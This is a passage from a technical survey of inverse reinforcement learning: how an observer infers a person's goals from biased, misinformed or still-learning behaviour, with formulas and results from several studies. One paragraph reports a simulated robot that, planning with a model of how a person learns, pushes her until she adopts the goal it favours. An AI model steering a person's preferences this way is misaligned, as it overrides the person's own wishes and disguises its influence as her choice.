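For example, someone might barely care about fruit, valuing an apple at 0.01 and a banana at −0.01. When β = 2, she pulls lever A with probability 0.506. If her tastes were reversed, the probability would be 0.494. An error of 0.012 in the modelled probability can therefore reverse the inferred preference. If an assistant then pulls the wrong lever for her, she loses only 0.012 per pull, but that is the whole difference in expected value between the levers.

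Requiring the rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can make them arbitrarily large without affecting any choice. But the proof doesn't apply if the observer knows that the agent's choices make at least some minimum difference to the agent.

All of these are worst-case results. A rule fails if the observer confuses a single pair of reward functions, even if the observer would be nearly right about most people.

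### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach both a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers θ, and their observer chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the model of the person by the *KL divergence* between her true policy π\* and the assumed policy π̃:

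KL(π\* ‖ π̃) = Σ_a π\*(a | s) × log[ π\*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ]

This is zero if the two policies are the same.

The pessimistic result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred θ has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

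In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers give her more reward if θ is close to 1, and low numbers give her more if θ is close to 0. The observer assumes Boltzmann choice, which is correct except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person vastly overrates a narrow range of numbers around 1. The range can be so narrow that she rarely picks from it, although each number in it is more likely than any number outside it. If she picks 1 in the only demonstration, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happens to see.

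The optimistic result needs two conditions. One is that a single θ fits the behaviour best. The other is *strong log-concavity*: as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some c > 0. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises then cannot become more likely again as θ rises further. Under these conditions,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × average of KL(π\* ‖ π̃)

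where θ̃ is the inferred value and θ\* the true one. The average on the right is over the states that the person visits. The squared error in the goal is therefore at most proportional to the error in the model.

With unlimited data, the observer chooses the θ whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the person's behaviour. At the true θ\*, the divergence is the model's error. Log-concavity makes the divergence rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from its minimum, so if the divergence at θ\* is small, θ\* must be close to the θ the observer chose.

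In the lever example, an apple is worth θ, which lies between −1 and 1, and a banana is worth −θ. With an assumed β of 2, c is 0.44. If the person's true β is 1.5, the divergence is 0.019. The bound then limits the error in θ to 0.29, and the actual error is 0.25.

Ordinary behaviour can break the log-concavity condition. Hong and colleagues give an example in a grid of nine squares where going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

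They also show that a small error in the discount rate or in the transition probabilities causes only a small divergence. For the discount rate, the divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*) ]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. This can be a very loose limit. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.95, it is 40, which would allow the person to do things that the model considers practically impossible.

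### Why the two results are compatible

Hong and colleagues conclude that a small error in the discount rate causes only a small error in the inferred goal, while Skalse and Abate conclude that it can make the inferred goal almost unrelated to the true one. Both are right, because they make different assumptions about what the observer already knows.

Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including Ann's and Beth's. If the observer doesn't know how much the party and the hangover matter, many combinations predict exactly the same behaviour. These combinations all give the behaviour the same probability, so c is zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues doesn't limit the error. If the observer knows there is no hangover and only has to infer the value of the party, this ambiguity disappears. Hong and colleagues assume there is no such ambiguity, because they regard it as a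 separate problem.

The two papers also measure errors differently. If an observer thinks an apple is worth −0.01 to someone when it is worth 0.01, Hong and colleagues count an error of 0.02, whereas Skalse and Abate count an error of 1 because the observer has the person's preference backwards. Skalse and Abate object that an inferred reward isn't necessarily safe to act on just because it is numerically close to the true one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between the true and inferred rewards can have large effects on performance in a new environment.

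The harm from a wrong decision rule depends heavily on how much the observer already knows about the goal. An observer who only has to infer one missing number can tolerate errors that would be disastrous when inferring an entire reward function.

### Experiments with biased agents

Hong and colleagues ran experiments of the easier kind, with only one number to infer. In three small grids, an agent could travel past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a closer square worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a direction the agent didn't choose. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards, but the observer, who had to infer the goal's value, assumed that they did neither. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the model and the demonstrator, and small divergences caused small errors.

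Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. They collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then mixed a near-optimal policy with the imitation in varying proportions, and used the mixture as the observer's model. The inferred position became more accurate as they gave the imitation more weight. Some improvement was inevitable, because the imitation also served as the true behaviour. But the experiment also showed that the error fell gradually, and that a nearly correct model did not produce a wildly wrong answer.

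In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested larger mistakes about the decision rule. They created each kind of irrational agent by changing one part of the Bellman equation. Some agents were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, or felt losses more strongly than gains. Others looked only a few steps ahead or discounted the future too steeply. The researchers placed these agents in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer used exact Bayesian inference to infer the reward function from up to 30 of the agent's actions.

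An observer who knew the agent's decision rule often learned more about the rewards from an irrational agent than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for some degree of every type of bias except the unequal treatment of gains and losses. A biased planner may act differently under reward functions that would all lead a perfect planner to do the same thing.

In one simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars, and an observer tried to infer which of four possible reward functions she had. The observer was scored by log loss, the average of −log of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who learned nothing would score 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four reward functions, and the observer's log loss was 1.383. When she planned only three steps ahead, she sometimes left the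 road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice, inference became much worse, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Chan and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted walker on a frozen lake with holes in the ice and two rewards, one close and one farther away. She can plan at most four steps ahead, so she heads for the closer reward without considering the other. A Boltzmann chooser would take that route only if the closer reward were worth nearly as much as the farther one, so the observer concludes that it is, even though her route gives no information about the farther reward's value.

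In many cases, an observer who knew the type of the agent's bias but not its strength inferred her goals much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Inference was also significantly better than under Boltzmann choice when the agent looked only a few steps ahead but the observer thought she discounted the future steeply. These agents were all simulated, and the observer considered only a small set of rewards that included the true one.

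### A driver who overlooks the ice

In those experiments, the observer can mistake a bias for a preference. The opposite problem is a bias whose effects no reasonable preference can reproduce. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who plans as if some of the objects on the road weren't there. She notices more objects when they matter to her plan, but keeping each one in mind takes effort, and she tends to ignore ice. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting a parked car and −10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4.

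Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trips and fitted a model that assumes full attention. They gave the model the true rewards and fitted bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between two cones, along with the discount rate, β and a probability of acting at random. Even the best combination didn't reproduce the driver's behaviour. She drove over two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model's trips crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. They were also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

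This doesn't prove that no reward function could fit, since Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of bonus. If every move in every square could have its own reward, an observer could match how often the driver makes each move in each square. For Boltzmann choice, it is enough to set

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β

and calculate the rewards from the Bellman equation. But these rewards would describe a lapse of attention as a liking for certain moves in certain squares, and would be a poor guide to what she wants on any other road.

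Banerjee and colleagues also did the reverse, using the true rewards to infer what 1,000 simulated drivers tended to overlook. They could estimate the tendency to ignore ice or cones well, but not the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for a crash is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour provides little evidence about this bias.

### Information that the observer lacks

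A person can also look irrational because the observer is wrong about her options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches her eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

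Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids by randomly varying which routes the person considered and which routes the robot thought she considered. The median loss was zero in every category of mistake they tested, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to affect what it did. Some mistakes helped. If the person would choose the same route from the options she considers as from the options the robot thinks she considers, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped, the average loss is exactly zero, because swapping them turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one.

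The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best route and each side had options that the other lacked. The robot could then infer the opposite of what she wanted. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, while the robot assumed that she had also considered staying away from it. She had to cross lava to reach the goal, so the robot misjudged how much she minded lava. This error reduced its reward by 0.666, in a task where reaching the goal earned 2.

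In other cases, the person knows something the observer doesn't. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of patients, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. An observer who has only the records sees similar patients receive different treatments, and may conclude that B is better for everyone and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. If the observer assumes Boltzmann choice, the three-to-one odds imply that B is better by log(3)/β for every patient. An assistant that acted on this would give B to everyone, including the patients who would do better on A.

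Benac and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much information might be missing. They first fit a single reward function to the records. Then they keep it fixed and look for the smallest separate adjustments to the rewards for each patient that would make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. The total size of these adjustments is their measure of the missing information. In their experiments, this total grew in proportion to the amount of information they had removed and changed little when they removed details that didn't matter to the decisions.

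The method assumes the doctors are experts, and the records alone cannot confirm this. Doctors who gave treatment A to a randomly chosen quarter of their patients would leave the same records as doctors who had checked everyone's blood pressure.

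## Watching an agent that is still learning

Changes in a learner's behaviour can be evidence of what she wants. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) that this idea is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. When Stuart Russell introduced the field in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

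### Simulating the learner

Giles and Chan give each candidate reward function its own simulated learner and judge the candidate by how well that learner predicts the real learner's actions. In their experiments, a learner keeps a table of action-value estimates that all start at zero, and it picks actions by Boltzmann choice. It updates the table only at the end of a *trajectory*, one complete run through the task.

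They tested three learning rules, which all move an estimate towards a target y, by a step that shrinks with N, the number of times she has taken that action in that state:

Q(s, a) ← [ N × Q(s, a) + y ] / (N + 1)

They differ in the target:

- Q-learning: y_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1})
- Direct evaluation: y_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … up to the end of the trajectory
- TD(λ): y_t = r_t + γ [ λ y_{t+1} + (1 − λ) V(s_{t+1}) ]

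V(s) is the average of her current estimates in state s, weighted by how often she would take each action. The usual form of Q-learning takes the highest estimate instead. A Q-learner relies on her estimate of the next state's value, while direct evaluation uses only the rewards that followed. TD(λ) mixes the two, and is the same as Q-learning at λ = 0 and direct evaluation at λ = 1.

Suppose a beginner takes two steps and reaches a prize worth 4, with γ = 0.98. The target for her second step is 4 under all three rules. The target for her first step is 0 under Q-learning, 3.92 under direct evaluation and 1.96 under TD(0.5). A Q-learner who starts again from the same square has no more reason to take that first step than she had before, so if she goes a different way, the observer shouldn't conclude that she disliked the prize.

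### What a change in behaviour reveals

In the two-lever example, Giles and Chan vary how reliably each lever gives its usual fruit, and measure how much the observer learns by *mutual information*, the average reduction in his uncertainty. If two goals are equally likely, finding out which is right is worth 1 bit. With the numbers used earlier (rewards of 1 and −1, β = 2, and a newcomer who moves her estimate halfway to the first outcome), two pulls are worth:

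| Chance that a lever gives its usual fruit | Bits from someone who knows the odds | Bits from a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 55% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.16 |

At 50% the levers are interchangeable, so someone who knows the odds pulls them at random whatever her tastes. A newcomer doesn't know this and reacts to the fruit she gets, so her mistake about the levers reveals her taste. This evidence eventually disappears, because her estimates for both levers approach zero as she averages over more pulls.

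Giles and Chan also built a case in which watching a fixed policy doesn't help the observer tell which candidate reward function is the true one. In an environment with four states and three actions, they chose a reward function and made three more from it by potential-based shaping. A fixed Boltzmann chooser behaves identically under all four, so the probability of the true one stays at 25% however long the observer watches. When the agent learned by direct evaluation with β = 5, that probability approached 100% over 500 trajectories.

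This works because she has not tried some actions yet. In direct evaluation, the shaping terms along a trajectory cancel out, leaving only −Φ(s), if the potential is zero at the end. Every action she tries in state s therefore looks worse by Φ(s), while an untried action keeps its starting estimate of zero. If Φ(s) is large and positive, her first choice disappoints her and she tries something else. If it is very negative, she sticks with her first choice. Once she has tried every action in s, Φ(s) no longer affects the gaps between her estimates.

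The observer can tell the four reward functions apart only because he knows her estimates started at zero. Wiewiora's result implies that different starting estimates could produce the same behaviour.

In more ordinary environments, a learner can still reveal more than an expert. Giles and Chan used a grid of 25 squares with one hole and two reward squares, on which the agent sometimes slipped sideways. A Q-learner could be more informative than a fixed Boltzmann chooser at β = 2, but it was less informative at β = 10. In small, randomly generated environments, each of the learner's trajectories contained less information on average than the fixed agent's, but the total over 200 trajectories was higher. Giles and Chan attribute this to the learner's reactions to different experiences, which provide evidence on many questions, whereas a fixed agent's behavior keeps providing evidence on the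 same one.

Some learners reveal very little. Guo and colleagues study the *multi-armed bandit*, a machine with several levers that pay out at unknown rates. A learner might pull levers at random for a set number of rounds and then stick with whichever has paid best. Her average regret shrinks towards zero, but an observer finds out only which lever she chose, because the payouts don't affect how she explores. If the payouts do affect her exploration, the observer can infer how much worse a lever is from when she gives up on it. Even then, if she pulls a lever n times on average, no method can guarantee an average error below 1 / (16√n) in its estimated payout. Making that limit ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many pulls of a lever she is trying to give up.

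The evidence also becomes harder to use as she settles on one lever. In October 2026, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, studied learners who pull lever a with probability

q_a = v( (μ_a − κ) / σ_a )

where μ_a is her estimate of the payout, σ_a is her uncertainty about it, v is a fixed increasing function and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Her uncertainty depends on her initial uncertainty, the noise in the payouts and how often she has pulled each lever, so an observer who knows the first two can calculate it without seeing any payouts. He can then recover the gap between her estimates for two levers:

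μ_a − μ_b = σ_a v⁻¹(q_a) − σ_b v⁻¹(q_b)

Suppose there are two levers, both uncertainties are 0.5 and v is the normal distribution function. If she pulls one lever 84% of the time, the gap is 1.0. At 99% it is 2.3 and at 99.9% it is 3.1, so an error of 0.9 percentage points in the observed frequency changes the inferred gap by 0.8. Near 50%, the same error changes it by only 0.02. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which she is still exploring. In their simulations, assuming a somewhat wrong v caused a limited error. This method recovers her current beliefs about the levers, which may be wrong.

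### The wrong kind of learner

Giles and Chan used the grid again to measure how much a wrong assumption harms the inference. Each of the two reward squares could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 candidate reward functions and a prior probability of 4% for the true one. They ran 150 simulations for each combination of agent and assumption, and the observer watched 181 trajectories in each.

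When the observer treated a Q-learner as a fixed agent, or a fixed agent as a Q-learner, the probability he assigned to the true reward function averaged barely above 4% by the end. In most runs he may well have been confident in a wrong candidate rather than still undecided, because multiplying the likelihoods of so many trajectories usually concentrates the probability on a few candidates.

Early trajectories distorted the observer's inferences the most. Whether he mistakes a learner for a fixed agent or a fixed agent for a learner, the real or simulated learner gradually comes to behave like the fixed agent. Later trajectories on their own therefore gave better answers, but Bayes' rule also multiplies in the likelihoods of the early ones. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise a task before researchers start recording them, as is already common.

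Assuming the wrong value of λ did much less harm than treating the learner as fixed. When the learner's true λ was 0.5, the true reward function ended up with a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Results were about as bad only when the assumed and true values were near opposite ends of the range, and even then the probability stayed above 4%.

These results suggest that an observer should worry more about what kind of agent he is watching than about the exact settings of her learning rule. But the test compared only two kinds of agent and varied one parameter. Every simulated learner kept the same sort of table, started it at zero and used Boltzmann choice with a β that the observer knew. The variety-seeker at the lever machine, who keeps no estimates at all, falls outside this family. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved some guarantees that don't require a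 known learning rule.)

The known starting point may explain part of the harm. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) simulated decision-makers who chose which patient should receive each donated liver. The patient and organ features came from real records, and the goal to be inferred was a set of weights on eight features. One observer assumed a fixed agent. Another assumed a learner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and estimated her starting beliefs from her decisions. The table gives the total error in the inferred weights for five of the seven kinds of decision-maker. Giving every feature the same weight would produce an error of 0.477.

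| Simulated decision-maker | Error if assumed fixed | Error if assumed a Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.121 |
| Updates by Bayes' rule and acts on a random draw from her beliefs | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| Learns the right weights all at once | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Moves steadily towards the right weights | 0.266 | 0.225 |
| Learns them, then partly forgets | 0.251 | 0.246 |

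Here, treating a fixed agent as a learner did no harm. A likely reason is that the observer could infer that the agent had started with correct, confident beliefs and so had nothing to learn. Giles and Chan's observer couldn't do this, because his simulated learners always started from zero. However, the comparison used only five runs, and the errors of the observer who assumed a fixed agent varied widely between them.

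### When the observer helps

An observer who acts on his conclusions also changes what the learner experiences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who doesn't yet know which of several levers she prefers. In each round she suggests a lever, and a robot pulls that lever or another. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

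If she already knew what she wanted and made only occasional random mistakes, the robot could pull whichever lever she had suggested most often, and the total expected loss would stay finite however long they played. If she is still learning, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose one lever always gives a known reward, while the other gives a higher reward on average but happens to start badly. She suggests the known lever and the robot pulls it. She gets no new evidence about the other lever, so she suggests the known one again, and the robot counts each repetition as further evidence that she prefers it.

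A robot designed for a learner can prevent this by pulling every lever now and then, at longer and longer intervals. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks to zero, as long as the lever the learner suggests most often is the one with the best average so far.

A poor learner can be easy to help. When levers pay 1 or 0, one simple strategy is to stay with a lever after a win and switch after a loss. A person using this strategy alone never stops returning to bad levers. But the robot can work out from each suggestion whether the previous pull paid, so in principle it can do as well as if it saw the rewards. In simulations with four levers and 50 rounds, a trained robot reduced her total loss to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help.

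Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each assumption about the person, and then tested every robot with every kind of simulated person. Besides win-stay, lose-shift, the learners were:

- a greedy learner, who takes the lever with the best average so far, except for a random choice 10% of the time
- a sampler, who draws a plausible payout for each lever from her beliefs and takes the highest
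- an optimist, who adds a bonus for uncertainty and chooses with some noise, a strategy that psychologists have used to model people
- a near-optimal planner, who weighs the value of exploring against immediate reward

The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward:

| Actual person | Assumed greedy | Assumed win-stay | Assumed sampler | Assumed optimist | Assumed planner | Assumed to know the payouts |
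|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Sampler | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Optimist | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Planner | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the person already knew the payouts made things worse for four of the five learners. In 16 of the 20 combinations with a wrong learning rule, the robot did better than it would have under that assumption. But in 11 of the 20, the person would have been better off with no robot at all. This is a less comforting result than the one for λ, and these rules differ from one another in more than a single setting. A robot that assumed a greedy learner helped everyone except the planner, who had little room to improve. (Even the robot trained for the planner slightly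 reduced her reward, because the training was only approximate.)

In another version of the task, the robot either pulls a lever itself or lets the person choose. Robots trained with a person who was still learning the payouts first pulled the levers evenly, so that she could learn the payouts before they relied on her choices. They then let her choose for a while, and spent the remaining rounds pulling the lever that seemed best from her choices. Robots trained with a person who already knew the payouts skipped the first stage.

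*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the problem to risk-averse people. The robot can see the rewards and uses a model of their bias to correct for it.

### Studies of real learners

Hüyük and colleagues also applied their approach to real decisions, using records of patients who registered for liver transplants in the United States between 1995 and 2020. This time they assumed only that the decision-makers' priorities changed smoothly. Two blood tests, INR and creatinine, had the least influence in 2000. Their influence rose after 2002, when a new severity score that relied heavily on both came into use. It fell later in the decade, as more patients received exceptions to the score, and rose again from 2015, when a cap on those exceptions took effect. The method had no information about these events.

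The timing suggests that the method detected real changes in behaviour. But the clinicians may not have been learning, since someone can follow a new scoring rule without changing her mind about which patients should come first. Hüyük and colleagues say that they don't claim to identify anyone's real intentions, and the results can't be checked against the clinicians' true priorities, which are unknown.

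Experiments with human learners have mostly studied how help changes what people do. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 52 people to play a game with six levers and 30 pulls. Players chose a lever, saw a program's suggestion and could then change their choice. They switched to the suggested lever only about 4% of the time, or about once per game. But the suggestions affected which levers they chose first in later rounds, so an observer who looked only for immediate agreement would have missed most of the influence.

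The players also explored in different ways. One group tried many levers early and then concentrated on the best, while the other explored at a steady rate throughout. Most of the first group scored best with a program that also explored less over time. Nearly 40% of the second group scored best with a program that usually took the best lever so far and explored at a constant low rate. An observer who assumes that everyone follows a single learning rule would therefore be wrong about some players.

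Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) tried to infer people's learning rule from data in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. Twelve people steered a robot arm that drifted to one side, and the researchers trained a neural network to model how these people's understanding of the arm changed, assuming that they acted almost optimally given what they believed at the time. In a second study, the robot used this model to teach ten other people, at first by exaggerating the drift. With this teaching, their commands were closer to the ideal ones than when they practised without it. The people and the robot all knew which points the arm had to reach, so the study didn't test whether an observer could recover an unknown goal.

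Tian and colleagues also simulated people whose goals could change. In one simulation, a person wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full, and the robot knew that only one of the three trays had enough room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into that tray with as little intervention as possible, and got no extra reward for changing her mind. But because it planned with a model of how she learned, it pushed harder at the start, until she wanted that tray too. An observer who inferred her goal only from her later behaviour would identify the goal the robot had given her.

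## Reading a goal from successive updates

An observer who sees a learner's policy before and after an update can try to infer the reward from the change. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Bob, who watches his friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob doesn't speak their language, so nobody can tell him the rules. He sees which moves Alice drops and adopts, and he wants to work out the aim of the game well enough to beat her. To calculate that aim, he has to assume a precise rule for how she changes her policy.

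### Inverting one improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner maximises her reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to her policy's entropy divided by β. Before each update, she works out the value Q(s, a) of every action, bonus included, on the assumption that she will carry on with her present policy π₁. She then switches to a new policy π₂, which is Boltzmann choice over those values. Computer scientists call this step *soft policy improvement*. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula shows that ln π₂(a | s) / β equals Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in state s. Potential-based shaping also shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount. So ln π₂ / β is itself a set of action values, for a reward function r̄ that differs from the true one only by shaping. Putting these values into the Bellman equation for π₁ gives

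r̄(s, a) = (1/β) × [ ln π₂(a | s) + γ × average over s′ of KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′)) ]

Two consecutive policies are therefore enough to infer the goal, provided the observer knows the discount rate and the transition probabilities. As with a fixed policy, an error in β only rescales the rewards.

Further updates can't remove the uncertainty about shaping. Giles and Chan's learner revealed the shaping because her untried actions kept their starting estimates of zero. This learner re-evaluates every action before she changes her policy, so the shaping cancels out of each update.

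Jacq and colleagues checked the formula in a small grid. The learner's first policy chose moves at random and scored −19.7, and the second scored 0.72. The observer inferred a reward function from those two policies, and an agent trained on it scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

The formula is less robust to a learner who improves more slowly than soft policy improvement would. At the lever machine, every pull leads back to the same state, so the KL term is the same for both levers and the inferred preference depends only on π₂. Suppose the apple lover starts with a habit of pulling lever B 90% of the time. With β = 2, soft policy improvement would take her to pulling lever A 92% of the time. If she goes only a quarter of the way, measured in log odds, she pulls A 26% of the time, up from 10%. An observer who takes this for her full response mistakes what remains of her habit for a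 preference. He infers that B is worth 0.52 more to her than A, when A is actually worth 1.2 more.

Jacq and colleagues also tested learners that don't follow the rule. One, soft value iteration, revises its estimates one Bellman step at a time, without evaluating the whole policy. Another, the random improver, moves by random amounts from the uniform policy towards the best one. The observer now saw 1,000 moves from each successive policy instead of the policy itself, and assumed that β was 1.4 when it was actually 3.3.

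| Learner | Improvements seen | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improver | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer scored below the learner only for Q-learning, and that gap is well within the variation between the ten runs. The random improver is an easier case than it sounds, because every policy along the way already favours the best actions.

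In larger tests, simulated robots learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, an observer trained on the inferred reward scored 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a two-legged runner and 1.53 with a four-legged one. With the one-legged robot Hopper, it scored −0.99, far worse than the first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper's many early falls made lying on the ground look rewarding. In all four tests, the observer started with a copy of the last observed policy, and the inferred reward started as that policy's log probabilities. Some of the success therefore comes from the learner's final behaviour rather than its updates, although copying alone would score only about 1.

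### Gradient steps and linear weights

Learners sometimes get worse from one policy to the next, which soft policy improvement rules out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes instead that the learner follows a gradient. Her policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, and each update moves them in the direction that increases her expected total reward fastest. She can still do worse after an update if the step is so long that it overshoots.

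The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the numbers of apples and bananas, with unknown weights ω. Let J be the matrix whose entry in row i and column k is the rate at which the expected total of feature k rises with parameter i. The gradient of the expected reward is then Jω, and with a step size α_t the update is

θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t J_t ω

J depends on the policy and the environment but not on the goal, so the observer can calculate it. The weights enter the equation linearly, and least squares recovers them:

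ω̂ = ( Σ_t α_t² J_tᵀJ_t )⁻¹ Σ_t α_t J_tᵀ(θ_{t+1} − θ_t)

For example, suppose the apple lover pulls lever A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)) and starts at θ = 0. Let the single feature be +1 for an apple and −1 for a banana. The feature's expected value per pull rises with θ at a rate of 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. With α = 1, she moves θ to 0.3 and now pulls A 57% of the time. The observer divides her move of 0.3 by the rate of 0.3 and gets the correct weight, 1. He reads her goal from the direction of her move, so it doesn't matter that she still pulls B 43% of the time.

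If apples and bananas had separate weights, this learner's updates would reveal only the difference between the two weights, because with one parameter she can gain an apple only by giving up a banana. The matrix in the formula has an inverse only if every change in the weights would have changed some update. This condition also fails if she already has the best policy when the observer starts watching, because her gradient is then zero.

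An observer who sees only trajectories has much more to estimate. He fits policy parameters to each batch of behaviour, a procedure called behavioural cloning, and estimates J from the same batch. He also has to find the step sizes, which Ramponi and colleagues do by alternating between choosing the best step sizes for the current weights and the best weights for the current step sizes. Doubling every step size and halving every weight fits equally well, so the observer can't determine the weights' overall scale, but he can determine their signs by requiring positive step sizes. Collecting more trajectories from each policy reduces the error in the weights. Watching more updates removes only part of it, because errors in J bias the least-squares estimate however many updates he combines.

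Ramponi and colleagues tested the method in a grid with five kinds of square, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and had enough trajectories, a single update was sufficient to recover the reward weights. The observer also recovered the weights from trajectories alone for all four learners tested, which used a policy gradient, Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. The method of Jacq and colleagues did not recover the weights of the policy-gradient learner, and it needed more updates than Ramponi and colleagues' method for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

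In the Hopper environment, Ramponi and colleagues inferred a reward that worked, while the earlier method failed again. The comparison isn't quite even, because their observer had to find only two weights, for forward movement and effort, while the earlier method's observer had to find a whole neural network.

In a preliminary test, a simulated car learned to join a busier road at a crossing. It followed a set of rules with adjustable thresholds, which has no gradient of the kind the method assumes, and the observer modelled it with a simple linear policy. After ten updates, the weights as shares of the total were:

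| | Time | Jerky driving | Harsh slowing | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Inferred | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as quite similar, and the inferred weights are in the right order. But relative to the weight on a crash, the inferred weight on time is about 25 times too large. An automated driver that acted on the inferred weights would accept far more risk to save a second.

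### A learner that uses REINFORCE

A list of features can leave out something that the learner cares about. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, do without one and represent the reward by a neural network. In exchange, they make a narrower assumption about the learner. She uses REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, with a small step size that the observer knows:

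θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α γ^t R(s_{t+1}) ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t, θ_t)

After each move, the rule makes the action she just took more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward. If the observer knew her parameters before and after the move, he could solve for R.

He has to estimate those parameters from behaviour, and her policy changes before he has seen much of it. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group consecutive episodes into bundles and fit one policy to each bundle, as if she had stopped learning for a while. They bound the average squared error in the fitted action probabilities by

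4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π| / δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

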